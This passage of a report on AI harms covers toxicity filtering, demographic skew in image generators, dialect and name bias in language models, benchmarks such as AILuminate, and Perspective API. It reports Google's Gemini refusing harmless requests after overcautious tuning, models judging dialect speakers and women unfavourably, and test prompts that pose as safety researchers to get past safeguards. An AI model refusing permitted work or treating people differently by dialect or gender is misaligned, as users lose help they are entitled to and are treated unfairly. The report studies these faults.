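| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the C4 model, but after every treatment it was less toxic. The DPO result is the most impressive, because developers commonly use preference training and the two models' losses were almost equal. Strong steering is a less fair comparison because it raised the 4chan model's perplexity by about 84 percent and the C4 model's by about 32 percent.

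These results don't justify ending filtering altogether. Toxicity after steering began to rise again once 4chan posts made up more than 10 percent of the training data. The experiment also added posts from one extreme forum to a clean dataset, whereas a developer must decide how to handle abuse already scattered through a web crawl. The untreated 4chan model is a concern for anyone who releases weights publicly, because users can leave out the steering or undo the later training.

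### Knowledge and disposition

Filtering has worked much better against dangerous knowledge than against toxic text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about hazardous biology before pretraining, and the resulting models resisted extensive retraining meant to restore the knowledge. Filtering out toxic text had no such lasting effect. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another project had trained on data filtered for harmful text, and these were not consistently harder to corrupt by retraining than unfiltered models.

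The researchers speculate that filtering works on knowledge but not on dispositions. They reason that a scientific fact is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that never reads them can't easily work it out. But rudeness requires no particular fact, so a model could pick it up from quarrels in novels or from news reports about abuse.

Toxicity seems to involve both, since a slur is a piece of knowledge but contempt can be expressed in everyday words. If the explanation is right, filtering should reduce slurs and other open abuse more than subtle insults. The results from Coalson and colleagues fit this prediction. Their filter cut the toxicity probability by 40 percent on the standard measure, but by only 27 percent when scored by a classifier trained to detect implicit toxicity. However, the filter relied on a classifier trained mostly on open abuse, so it may simply have left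 more of the subtle abuse in the data.

The medical filtering experiment gives mixed evidence, evidently because the method of filtering matters as well as the content removed. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions. Models trained with only individual medical tokens filtered out were easier to control than unfiltered ones, perhaps because they could distinguish words they had learned to predict from words they hadn't. That distinction wouldn't help with toxic sentences made of ordinary words. Models trained without whole medical documents were harder to control, but this result may not apply to toxicity either, because the filtering removed knowledge rather than a disposition.

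### An experiment that could settle the question

Advocates and critics of filtering both found in their pretraining experiments that models trained on less toxic text produced less of it before any further treatment. They disagree about what happens after post-training, where the evidence has a gap. Coalson and colleagues applied preference training to their unfiltered model but not to their filtered ones. Li and colleagues applied it to models trained with and without 4chan data, but they didn't test a filter on an ordinary web crawl.

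A better experiment would start with one web crawl and train three models on equal amounts of text. The first would train on text with the toxic passages replaced, the second would train with them left in, and the third would also see them but be penalised for predicting them. All three would then get the same post-training. The researchers would measure toxic output, the ability to recognise abuse, and the quality of answers to harmless questions in several dialects. They would also measure how much toxicity returned after hostile retraining.

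The researchers would then repeat the experiment with a body of knowledge such as medicine. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, filtering should work better than suppression for medicine but not for toxicity. But filters miss some toxic text, which could produce the same result. To rule out that explanation, the researchers could invent a group of people and plant insults about them in marked documents, so that a filter could remove every one. If the filtered model still demeaned the group when provoked, it must have generalised from hostility elsewhere in the data.

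This experiment would be practical at a small scale, since each of Li and colleagues' training runs took less than 12 hours on 16 chips, but the result might not hold for a model hundreds of times larger. Until someone runs it, the most reasonable policy is probably to filter out the worst material and teach the model to recognise and avoid the rest, since the evidence for deliberately adding abusive text comes from small models and a single forum.

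### How often current models produce toxic text

Most of these figures describe pretrained models that continue a piece of text, not chatbots that have had safety training. GPT-2's 48 percent is therefore almost no guide to what a claimant would encounter today. *TriEval* (Srikantha, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested models closer to those in use, with prompts designed to provoke toxic replies, and found clear differences between the open models and the closed one. But the four models date from 2023 and 2024, and one of them, Claude Haiku, also graded all the answers, including its own. None of these studies shows how often the leading chatbots of late 2026 produce toxic text, either in ordinary use or when provoked.

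Artificial prompts may also draw out less toxicity than real users' prompts do. Surana and colleagues describe a set of 2,546 prompts that other researchers selected from more than a million real conversations with 25 models. These prompts drew more toxic replies than ToxiGen's did, even when the prompts were about equally toxic.

There is even less evidence about languages other than English, although test prompts exist. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) describes PolygloToxicityPrompts, a collection of 425,000 prompts in 17 languages, but the paper's experiments used about 1,500 of the English ones.

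Measuring how often the office's own assistant gives toxic replies takes a large sample. If none of *n* randomly chosen replies is toxic, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. With 3,000 clean replies, the office could rule out a rate above 0.1 percent, but a rate of 0.1 percent would still mean 1,000 toxic replies in a million. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean replies.

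The office should separately test how the assistant responds to provocation, including insults aimed at it and threats that claimants paste in, because a few hundred such cases would barely change an average dominated by ordinary questions. It also needs a separate sample for each language, and people rather than a classifier should grade the replies in Haitian Creole.

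## What should a model show when its data misrepresent people?

An insult is a fault regardless of what the model's other replies contain. Misrepresentation is harder to judge because someone must first decide what a fair set of outputs would contain. Suppose the benefits office wants an image generator to illustrate a leaflet with "a family applying for food aid". If every picture shows a Black mother with three children, the leaflet repeats a stereotype. But the office could want pictures that match its claimants, show every group equally often, or follow whatever its designer asks for, and each choice would produce a different leaflet.

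### How skewed data become skewed outputs

Some groups barely appear in the training data, either because they publish less online or because filters removed their pages, as C4's blocklist did with much African American English. The model then defaults to what was more common in its training data. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) compares two image generators' pictures of everyday scenes, with and without a country named in the prompt. For events such as weddings, images from prompts that named no country most resembled those for Australia, Germany and the United States, and least resembled those for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea.

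Other groups appear often, but mainly in certain roles. A model can exaggerate such a pattern as well as copy it. Image generators usually have a setting that makes pictures fit the prompt more closely at the expense of variety, which favours whatever is typical. A simple formula shows the effect. If a share *p* of the pictures of some job show men, and the model sharpens its preferences by a power *k*, the new share is:

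*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

About 78 percent of American computer programmers are men. If a model's training pictures matched that share, then with *k* at 3, 98 percent of the programmers it generated would be men. Real generators are more complicated, but the formula shows how a model could nearly erase a minority of 22 percent even if no picture in its data were false.

A model can also learn an accidental cue, which researchers call a spurious correlation, as CLIP did when it relied on babies to recognise pacifiers. Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, found this cue by using software to list the objects in each picture and then comparing CLIP's accuracy with and without each object. CLIP was also 45 points better at recognising a can opener when the picture included a can. A person still has to judge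 which cues are accidental, since yellow is a sensible clue to a taxi even though some taxis aren't yellow. Earlier image models relied on gender to guess hair colour, but CLIP did not, so it is also worth testing for a cue before assuming that a model has learned it.

### Counting who appears

The simplest measurement is to give an image model the same prompt many times and count who appears. Naik and Nushi did this in 2023 with DALL-E 2 and the first version of Stable Diffusion, having three people label each picture. Of 43 occupations, DALL-E 2 came within five percentage points of the actual share of women in only eight, and Stable Diffusion in seven. DALL-E 2 showed no Black people in 72 percent of occupations. The share of women in its pictures still correlated strongly with labour statistics (0.84 out of a maximum of 1), because the model had roughly learned which jobs employ more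 women but exaggerated the differences.

The finding that no images of programmers showed women comes from this study. Microsoft's summary mentions 500 images, while the paper describes 50 for each occupation. Even with 50, chance is an unlikely explanation. If each image had a 22 percent chance of showing a woman, the chance of seeing none in 50 would be about 4 in a million.

Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have strong defaults too. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 four prompts that most people would consider interchangeable, 400 times each. The table shows the percentage of pictures that software classified as showing men.

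| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

Pooling the two models' results would give 61.5 percent women, which looks like a mild skew but describes neither model. The software also labelled about 96 percent of the people in each model's pictures as white. That figure may be too high for Gemini, because a separate measurement placed 71 percent of its pictures of "a person" in the two middle categories of a six-step skin tone scale. Most of these studies rely on software that infers race from faces, which is an unreliable method.

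Newer models aren't reliably fairer. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, compared four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations. Women's share of the pictures was on average 27 percentage points below their share of the workforce in the oldest model, 31 points below in the third and 20 points below in the newest. The newest showed far more female teachers and social workers, but 98 percent of its pilots were men, compared with 80 to 88 percent in the older models. Sharpening can't explain all of these gaps. Women make up 82 percent of American social workers, so a model that exaggerated the workforce's imbalance would have shown even more women, but two of the older models showed only 22 percent. The pictures those models learned from probably didn't reflect the workforce.

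The default can also depend on how many people are in the picture. In *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026) gave GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4 25 prompts from university course materials. GPT Image 2's pictures of one person showed 125 men and 9 women, but its pictures of groups showed 240 men and 212 women. Women earn about a quarter of American bachelor's degrees in computer science, so the model showed far too few women alone and, by that standard, too many in groups. This may be because its maker trained it to vary the people within a picture, which would not affect pictures of one person. Imagen 4 had a similar but weaker pattern.

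A model may also be balanced on one attribute and skewed on another. *BAFIS* (2026), a test in English and German, found that DALL-E 3 showed women and men equally often, but every model it tested favoured white faces in both languages. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) requested images of people with particular jobs, home towns and surnames and compared the results with census data. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was furthest from the census overall, yet it had the widest range of skin tones. Google's Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented white people the most. The ranking of the models therefore depends on the measure used.

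Even if a model shows each group in the right proportion, it may depict some groups less favourably than others. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, asked 27 image generators for equal numbers of people from 14 racial, ethnic and national categories, without mentioning looks. Three automated measures of attractiveness did not all rank the same group highest, but all three ranked the Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian faces lowest. Because the measures might favour white faces, the researchers also applied them to photographs of real people. On the two main measures, the gap between white and Black faces was about twice as large in the generated pictures as in the photographs, which suggests that the generators contributed to the gap.

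AI-generated pictures may affect how people treat one another. Alvero and colleagues had 570 adults rate job applicants in a simulated hiring exercise. Participants who had first seen AI-generated faces chosen for attractiveness gave real applicants lower ratings and advanced fewer of them to interview. Retouched photographs had no such effect. The experiment used unusually attractive faces, so ordinary generated pictures might have a smaller effect.

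### Changing one detail

For text, researchers often write two prompts that differ in a single attribute and compare the answers. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave models statements with the same meaning in African American English and standard American English, then asked about the speaker without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, convicted them and sentenced them to death more often. Training on human preferences had made the newer models' answers much more favourable when the researchers asked about Black people directly, but it had not removed the covert prejudice against speakers of the dialect.

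A benefits office that uses an assistant to summarise cases for caseworkers could miss this fault. One claimant might write "my sister be working nights" and another "my sister usually works nights", which means the same thing. The assistant might describe the first sister as less reliable without using a slur or mentioning race in either summary. The office would find the fault only by comparing summaries across dialects.

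*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui et al., 2025) found that models also associated these speakers with negative traits. Unlike in the American study, naming the dialect produced more bias than showing the models text written in it, so covert prejudice isn't always the larger problem. Neither study included the leading models of late 2026.

Names can have the same effect as dialect. Entezami and colleagues had GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 assign fictional students to software teams, and swapped the names between profiles so that the same skills appeared under different names. Each profile suited two teams equally well, and the models chose one of those two 99.2 percent of the time. But when the choice was between core development and interface design, GPT-5.2's odds of choosing core development were 2.8 times as high for men as for women. If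 a woman had a 50 percent chance of being assigned to core development, a man with the same skills would have about a 74 percent chance.

The bias was larger when the model was given only names. Details about a person's skills reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The office could therefore give the model the facts that a decision requires and leave out the claimant's name.

### When a model stands in for people

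In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) warn against having a model play human participants, as an office might do when recruiting claimants for a trial is slow. They tested four models through studies with 3,200 people and 16 demographic identities.

They give two reasons to expect models to misrepresent people. Online text rarely records who wrote it, so a model learns what blind people think partly from sighted people writing about them. Training also rewards likely answers, which pushes a model towards one typical reply even when members of a group would give many different ones. The experiments supported both points. For some identities, the models' answers were closer to what outsiders imagined members would say than to what members said themselves, and the answers varied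 less than real people's did.

Suppose that of 30 real wheelchair users, ten mention the office's website, ten their payslips and ten a rude caseworker. A model playing 30 wheelchair users might mention the entrance ramp 27 times. The office would improve the ramp and never learn about the payslips. Wang and colleagues found that identifying a person by a typical name instead of a label, and making the model's word choice more random, reduced these faults but didn't remove them. Simulated claimants may still help check that a form works before real people try it, but they can't show what those people need.

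### Accuracy for each group

When there is a right answer, the office can measure how often each group gets it. Suppose the assistant is 95 percent accurate for the nine-tenths of claimants who write in English and 60 percent accurate for everyone else. Its average accuracy is:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%

Among 10,000 claimants, 450 of the 9,000 English speakers and 400 of the other 1,000 get a wrong answer, so a tenth of the claimants receive nearly half of the errors. Most managers would probably still be satisfied with the average accuracy. An upgrade could raise that average while lowering accuracy for the smaller group. If accuracy rose to 97 percent for English speakers and fell to 50 percent for the rest, the average would go up to 92.3 percent.

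Microsoft therefore recommends reporting the accuracy of the worst-served group next to the average. This requires enough test questions from each group. A random sample of 200 questions would include only about 20 from the smaller group, and 12 correct answers out of 20 would be consistent with a true accuracy from about 39 to 78 percent. The office should write a few hundred questions for each language instead of sampling them in proportion to its claimants. It should also test combinations of groups, because a model that does well for women and for Creole speakers might still do badly for women who write in Creole.

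People agree in principle that a model should be equally accurate for everyone, since a wrong deadline is wrong no matter who asks. They disagree about what a model should aim for when it generates pictures or invents characters, because these have no correct answer of that kind.

### Four targets

One advantage of matching present statistics is that anyone can check the result. A teenager who asks what programmers look like gets an accurate impression of the job, including the fact that few women do it. But it isn't always clear which statistic to match. Gupta and Brown had to choose a figure for "cleaner", and in American data women were 29 percent of janitors and 89 percent of housekeepers. The right figure also depends on the country, and most of these studies used American figures. Naik and Nushi add that real workforces reflect past discrimination, so a model that matches them avoids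 making the pattern worse but isn't necessarily fair.

Supporters of equal shares would reply that someone who asks for "a programmer" isn't asking for a statistic. The picture will probably decorate a slide or a leaflet, where it mainly affects who viewers think belongs in the job. Showing women half the time avoids suggesting to anyone that the job isn't for them, and the developer needs no labour data to do it. With race, though, equal shares depend on the list of categories. Each group gets 25 percent if there are four categories and about 14 percent if there are seven, and neither list is natural. Equal shares can also hide a real problem, for example when a company with hardly any women executives publishes a brochure in which half the executives are women.

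Historical accuracy is the most defensible target when a prompt refers to real people or events. The men who signed the Declaration of Independence were white, so a picture that shows otherwise is factually wrong. This target gives little guidance for a prompt like "a family applying for food aid", which doesn't refer to specific people. Even for the past, it can be hard to know what is accurate, because surviving paintings and records left many people out.

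The remaining option is to let users decide. Unlike the model's maker, the office's designer knows where the leaflet will go. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) favours this approach because it makes the choice visible, so others can dispute it. But most people don't specify race or gender, and the model still has to depict someone of some race and gender. Letting users decide also doesn't stop them from making demeaning pictures.

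The choice of target can determine whether a model shows too few women or too many. Suppose 40 percent of the programmers in a model's pictures are women. Nizam and Davis measure the distance from a target by squaring the difference for each group and adding the results. If the target is equal shares, the error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and the model shows too few women. If the target is the 22 percent in labour statistics, the error is 0.18² + 0.18² ≈ 0.065, and the model shows too many.

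These targets suit different requests, so they conflict less than they seem to. A model could sensibly follow what the user specified first, then the factual record when the prompt concerns real people or events. For other prompts, such as "a programmer", choosing between statistics and equal shares is a value judgement that measurement can't settle, but the model's maker can at least state which it chose.

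### Gemini's pictures of people

A model that applies one demographic target to every prompt can produce historical errors, as Google's Gemini did in February 2024. When users asked for German soldiers of 1943, Gemini generated pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. It also depicted popes and American Founding Fathers as the wrong race or sex. On 22 February, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people.

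Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained the next day that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests. The original aim was reasonable, because a user anywhere in the world who asks for a picture of someone walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only white people. The mistake was to apply the same adjustment when the prompt already determined what the people should look like.

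Google began restoring the feature in late August 2024 with a new image model, Imagen 3, at first for paying users in English. Its later models seem to produce much less of the diversity that led to the suspension. Balestri's 1,600 pictures from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, made almost two years after the suspension, included no one whom the software classified as Black or East Asian, and Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented white people more than its two rivals. These tests don't show why, but Google may have weakened its adjustments after 2024, or the newer models may have learned from different data.

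### The American order on "woke AI"

The episode also influenced American policy. In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. Its first example is a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order names no company, but the description fits Gemini. The order also criticizes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs."

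Agencies may buy only models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user asked for those judgements or can readily see them. The order therefore supports historical accuracy and, through the exception for judgements the user asked for, the user's choice. A developer that disclosed how it varies the people in its model's pictures could arguably comply, although an agency might disagree.

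The best argument for the order is that the government shouldn't pay for a tool that changes facts without users knowing. But leaving a model alone doesn't make it neutral. Balestri's prompt "a human being" contained no ideology, yet one model produced 99 percent men and the other 86 percent women. People at each company chose the data and training that led to those results, whether or not they were thinking about representation. The order provides no way to tell a neutral default from a biased one.

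The rules that followed mostly require documentation. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Sellers have to provide a usage policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. An agency can also request the results of bias tests. The guidance sets no target for how often any group should appear. Agencies have to apply these requirements to image generators, whose pictures helped prompt the order, only "where practicable". The guidance expires after two years unless the office's director extends it.

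Agencies have continued to implement the order. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter in May about applying the principles to its contracts, and *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported a similar memo to defence buyers in October. The order doesn't bind a state benefits office, but it could affect the office indirectly if makers change the models they sell to everyone in order to keep federal customers.

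American law may also limit action in the other direction. Mucher and colleagues point out that the Supreme Court rejected racial balancing in a 2023 case about university admissions. They argue that if a public body required a vendor to show set proportions of each race, it could face a similar challenge, or a claim that it was forcing the company to express a message. They think it would be safer to require vendors to report how their outputs compare with census data. Their argument from the admissions case is an analogy, since generated pictures don't allocate places to anyone.

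### What the remedies cost

A maker that has chosen a target can try to reach it by collecting more pictures of underrepresented groups or by giving the existing ones more weight in training. The Waterbirds dataset, a standard test of whether models rely on accidental cues, has 1,057 training pictures of waterbirds on water and 56 on land. Counting each of the 56 about 19 times would balance the backgrounds, but the model might then memorise those pictures instead of learning what a waterbird looks like. Rebalancing by race or gender also requires someone to label the people in millions of pictures, and some of those labels will be wrong.

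Makers can instead add terms to the training loss. CLIP represents each picture as a list of numbers, and similar pictures have similar lists. Yang and colleagues added terms that make pictures of the same kind of bird more alike, whatever the background, and pictures of different kinds less alike. For a picture with similarity *s* to one of the same kind and *d* to one of another kind, the term is:

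loss = −ln σ((*s* − *d*)/τ)

This has the same form as the loss that trains a reward model on human preferences, and τ controls how much a given difference counts. Other terms separate the accidental cue from the object, for example by moving "baby" away from "pacifier". The table gives results on Waterbirds for a small version of CLIP. The model performed worst on images of landbirds on water.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst group |
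|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 90.8% | 44.9% |
| Standard classifier training | 93.5% | 54.4% |
| Extra weight on the worst group | 83.3% | 73.7% |
| Further training with CLIP's usual loss | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Added loss terms | 84.7% | 77.5% |

The added terms raised the worst group's accuracy by 33 points and lowered the average by 6. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the harm the mistakes cause, and a benefits office would probably accept it if the worst-served group were Creole speakers. The trade isn't inevitable, since both figures rose in a larger version of CLIP. Training with CLIP's usual loss did almost as well for the worst group, so the new terms explain only part of the gain. Their clearest advantage was that the model relied more on the bird and less on the background. On pacifiers, standard training raised the worst group's accuracy from 30.8 to 96.2 percent,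 the same gain as with the new method, though the test had only 50 images per category.

These methods require access to the model's training. Builders usually lack that access and rely on prompt expansion instead, in which software or a user adds details such as "female" or "Black" to the request. This mostly works, but in Naik and Nushi's tests, Stable Diffusion showed women in 60 percent of its pictures of "a male administrative assistant", and at least 9 percent of DALL-E 2's pictures for requests for Black mail carriers showed white people.

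Expansion can also lower variety and quality. Naik and Nushi measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated pictures with real photographs and is lower the more alike they are. DALL-E 2 scored 201 for "an announcer", 164 for "a male announcer" and 237 for "a female announcer". Most of the women in its pictures appeared to be East Asian, so correcting the gender skew had introduced a racial one. The distance also rises when pictures are too similar to one another, and Naik and Nushi suspect this lack of variety explains much of the poor score. These results are from 2023, and newer models may follow such details better.

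Nizam and Davis automated the process. A user picks a target, such as equal shares or national statistics, and a language model looks up the figures and gives sources and a confidence level. The software then splits the request into versions such as "a doctor with dark skin" in the chosen proportions. If it finds no reliable figures, as for "a smiling person", it defaults to equal shares of six skin types. In tests on four older image models, the results moved towards the chosen target. The method can't guarantee an exact match when the target concerns race, because people of the same race vary in skin tone. The proportions also apply only to a set of images, so a product that returns a single image can only meet its target across many users.

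When software adds words to a request without showing them, the added words may contradict the request, as happened with Google. Microsoft advises builders to let people see and control what the software adds. The benefits office doesn't need an automatic system for the leaflet. Its designer can describe several kinds of family, check that the pictures match the descriptions and are equally good, and show drafts to claimants before printing. The assistant's answers need more work because nobody reviews each one before a claimant reads it.

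## Do test scores measure harm?

Nobody at the benefits office can read every answer, so the office has to judge the assistant by test scores. It probably also chose the underlying model by comparing published scores. These scores help only if a better score means that fewer claimants are harmed.

Standard tests make it possible to compare models. If two makers use their own tests, and one reports that 1 percent of its model's replies are harmful while the other reports 3 percent, the difference may come entirely from the prompts they chose or from what they counted as harmful. The office can also repeat a standard test after each upgrade, and publishing a bad grade gives the maker a reason to improve. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) adds that rules such as the EU's AI Act have increased the demand for measurable evidence of safety, although they don't name a particular benchmark.

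Critics accept most of this but doubt that scores reflect harm to anyone. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) points out that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve users' exposure to harm, because researchers have rarely checked how the scale relates to anything outside the test. If it relates poorly, pressure on makers can backfire, because they can improve their scores without making their models safer.

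### From HELM to AILuminate

Stanford researchers released HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) in 2022 to test many models on the same tasks. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, 2023) reports that before HELM, makers had on average tested their models on only 17.9 percent of what became its core scenarios, and some models had been tested on no scenarios in common. By 2023 HELM covered 37 models and more than 40 scenarios, with toxicity as one part of a broad test of what models could do.

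AILuminate covers only harmful replies. MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium of companies and researchers, launched it in December 2024. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that 109 models have been tested with this family of benchmarks. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe in *AILuminate* how they built the first full version. They began with 12 hazards, including violent crime, self-harm, hate, defamation, privacy and "specialized advice" on medical, legal, financial or electoral matters.

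Three suppliers then wrote most of the 24,000 English prompts, half for practice and half for the official test. Some prompts imitate a person who asks outright for something harmful. Others imitate someone who knows a little about safeguards and, for example, claims to be a safety researcher. MLCommons keeps the official half secret so makers can't train on it.

Outside testing is awkward because testers want to keep their prompts secret and makers want to keep their models' weights secret. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a test that used encryption to protect both. The testers ran unused AILuminate prompts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside a sealed computing environment.

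A group of language models judges whether each reply violates the standard. The tested model's score is the percentage of replies judged to be violations. MLCommons converts this score into a grade by dividing it by a reference score, which is the worse of the scores of the two small open models that do best on the test.

| Grade | Rate of violating replies |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of all replies |
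| Very Good | At most half the reference's rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference's rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference's rate |

Most grades are therefore relative to the reference. Suppose the reference violates the standard in 2 percent of replies and another model does so in 0.9 percent, which earns that model a Very Good. If better small models later bring the reference rate down to 0.5 percent, the same model drops to Fair without having changed. This keeps pressure on developers to improve their models, but a buyer who compares grades from different years could easily misread them.

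MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists the first grades, which cover 15 systems from 2024. Four systems got Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. The two Fair systems were Mistral models, and both rose to Good when the testers filtered their output, so a grade can depend on the product around a model as well as on the model itself.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes the current standard, version 1.4, which gives each reply two scores from 0 to 2. The legitimization score measures how far the reply treats the harmful act as acceptable, and the enablement score measures how much practical help it gives. For most hazards, a 2 on either score is a violation. Suppose a claimant asks how to hide cash income from the benefits office. A reply that condemns fraud but then gives detailed instructions fails because it gets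 2 for enablement, despite getting 0 for legitimization. A reply that offers no method but calls hiding income normal also fails, because it gets 2 for legitimization.

### What an AILuminate grade leaves out

The benefits office would learn little about two of the three faults from a good AILuminate grade. In the specialized advice category, graders check whether a reply contains a disclaimer, not whether the advice is true. An assistant could tell a claimant that the deadline is 30 days when it is 10, add "please check with a professional", and pass. It could fail if it gave the right deadline without a disclaimer.

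The benchmark also mostly leaves out misrepresentation. MLCommons excludes bias because the test covers only single exchanges, and detecting bias may take repeated ones. The hate category does cover replies that demean people for characteristics such as race, so the benchmark is most informative about toxicity. Even for toxicity, Ghosh and colleagues caution that they did not develop their list of hazards to assess the risk of actual harm.

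The benchmark's developers were unusually open about such limits. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the team behind an earlier version listed ways their test could give people a false sense of safety, and that more than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on fixing them. There is also a practical reason for a disclaimer rule. Checking thousands of answers about law and medicine would take experts in every jurisdiction, whereas anyone can see whether a disclaimer is there. The rule makes grading consistent, but it doesn't measure whether an answer gives a claimant what they need.

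### From a broad idea to a number

Social scientists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as ideology or democracy. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) propose that AI researchers adopt social scientists' method, which separates four levels: a broad concept with all the meanings people attach to it, a precise definition, an instrument that follows the definition, and the scores it produces. AI researchers often skip the definition. For example, two well-known tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, left crowdworkers to decide whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

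Wallach and colleagues' main example is text that demeans social groups, which a benefits office would also want to measure. The office first has to choose the groups, perhaps disabled people, immigrants and people who receive food aid. It then needs patterns that a reader can recognise, and Wallach and colleagues suggest some from earlier research, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. The office might also include text that suggests people on food aid are lazy or dishonest. It is harder to decide whether an uncalled-for fraud warning in reply to a question about wages counts as demeaning, and claimants should have a say in that decision.

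The instrument could be two trained readers with written guidelines, who count each pattern in 1,000 replies to ordinary questions. Suppose they find 4 insults or insulting comparisons and 26 uncalled-for fraud warnings. The score is 30 if the definition includes the warnings and 4 if it doesn't. Training the readers better wouldn't settle which number is right, because the disagreement is about the definition. The main benefit of keeping the levels apart is that a claimant who couldn't say anything useful about a classifier can still object to the definition it follows.

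Wallach and colleagues then describe seven validity checks, which apply to both the definition and the instrument. The table shows how the office might use them.

| Check | What the office could do | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Show the definition and guidelines to a colleague | The patterns don't cover slurs |
| Content validity | Ask claimants what is missing | Disabled claimants object to being called "inspirational", which isn't on the list |
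| Convergent validity | Compare the readers' counts with another tested measure of the same thing | The two often disagree |
| Discriminant validity | Compare the counts with a measure of negative wording | Every blunt refusal counts as demeaning |
| Hypothesis validity | Check a known pattern, such as demeaning replies drawing complaints | Replies that drew complaints score no higher than the rest |
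| Predictive validity | See whether scores predict a related event, such as claimants abandoning a chat | Scores and abandoned chats are unrelated |
| Consequential validity | Watch what happens once staff act on the score | The assistant starts avoiding the subject of disability |

A failed check doesn't always show which level is at fault. If the scores don't match complaints, the readers may be missing the patterns, or the definition may leave out what upsets people. Trying a second instrument with the same definition helps. If the two instruments agree with each other but not with the complaints, the definition is more likely to be the problem.

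All this takes time, and Wallach and colleagues concede that persuading the field to adopt it would be a lot of work. A small office could still do the first two checks in an afternoon. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), an expert review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks, also offers a checklist for test designers.

### The rise and end of Perspective API

Researchers relied on Perspective API to measure toxicity for almost a decade without settling most of these questions. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched the classifier in 2017 to help people moderate online comments, and RealToxicityPrompts used it to score toxicity. It is free and quick, it came to cover 18 languages, and Google's name made it credible. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Each study that used it also gave the next team a reason to use it, because their results would then be comparable.

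In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study Perspective API. In 83 of them, researchers tested it against other classifiers. In 61 they used it to evaluate language models, in 50 to study online discussion, and in 29 to filter training data. The remaining 18 were critiques.

Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion, but it told the people labelling comments that either condition was enough. The link between toxicity and leaving is doubtful. In one experiment that Hartmann and colleagues cite, removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds made them spend less time on those feeds.

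Jigsaw's toxicity classifier also had faults. It scored each text without its context and used only the first 501 characters, so it would have missed an insult at the end of a long reply. It gave an abusive Hindi word a toxicity score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Early on, it rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. Jigsaw published that failure itself and ran a public competition to reduce such bias. But it never documented who had labelled the training data, so outsiders who measured the biases could not explain them.

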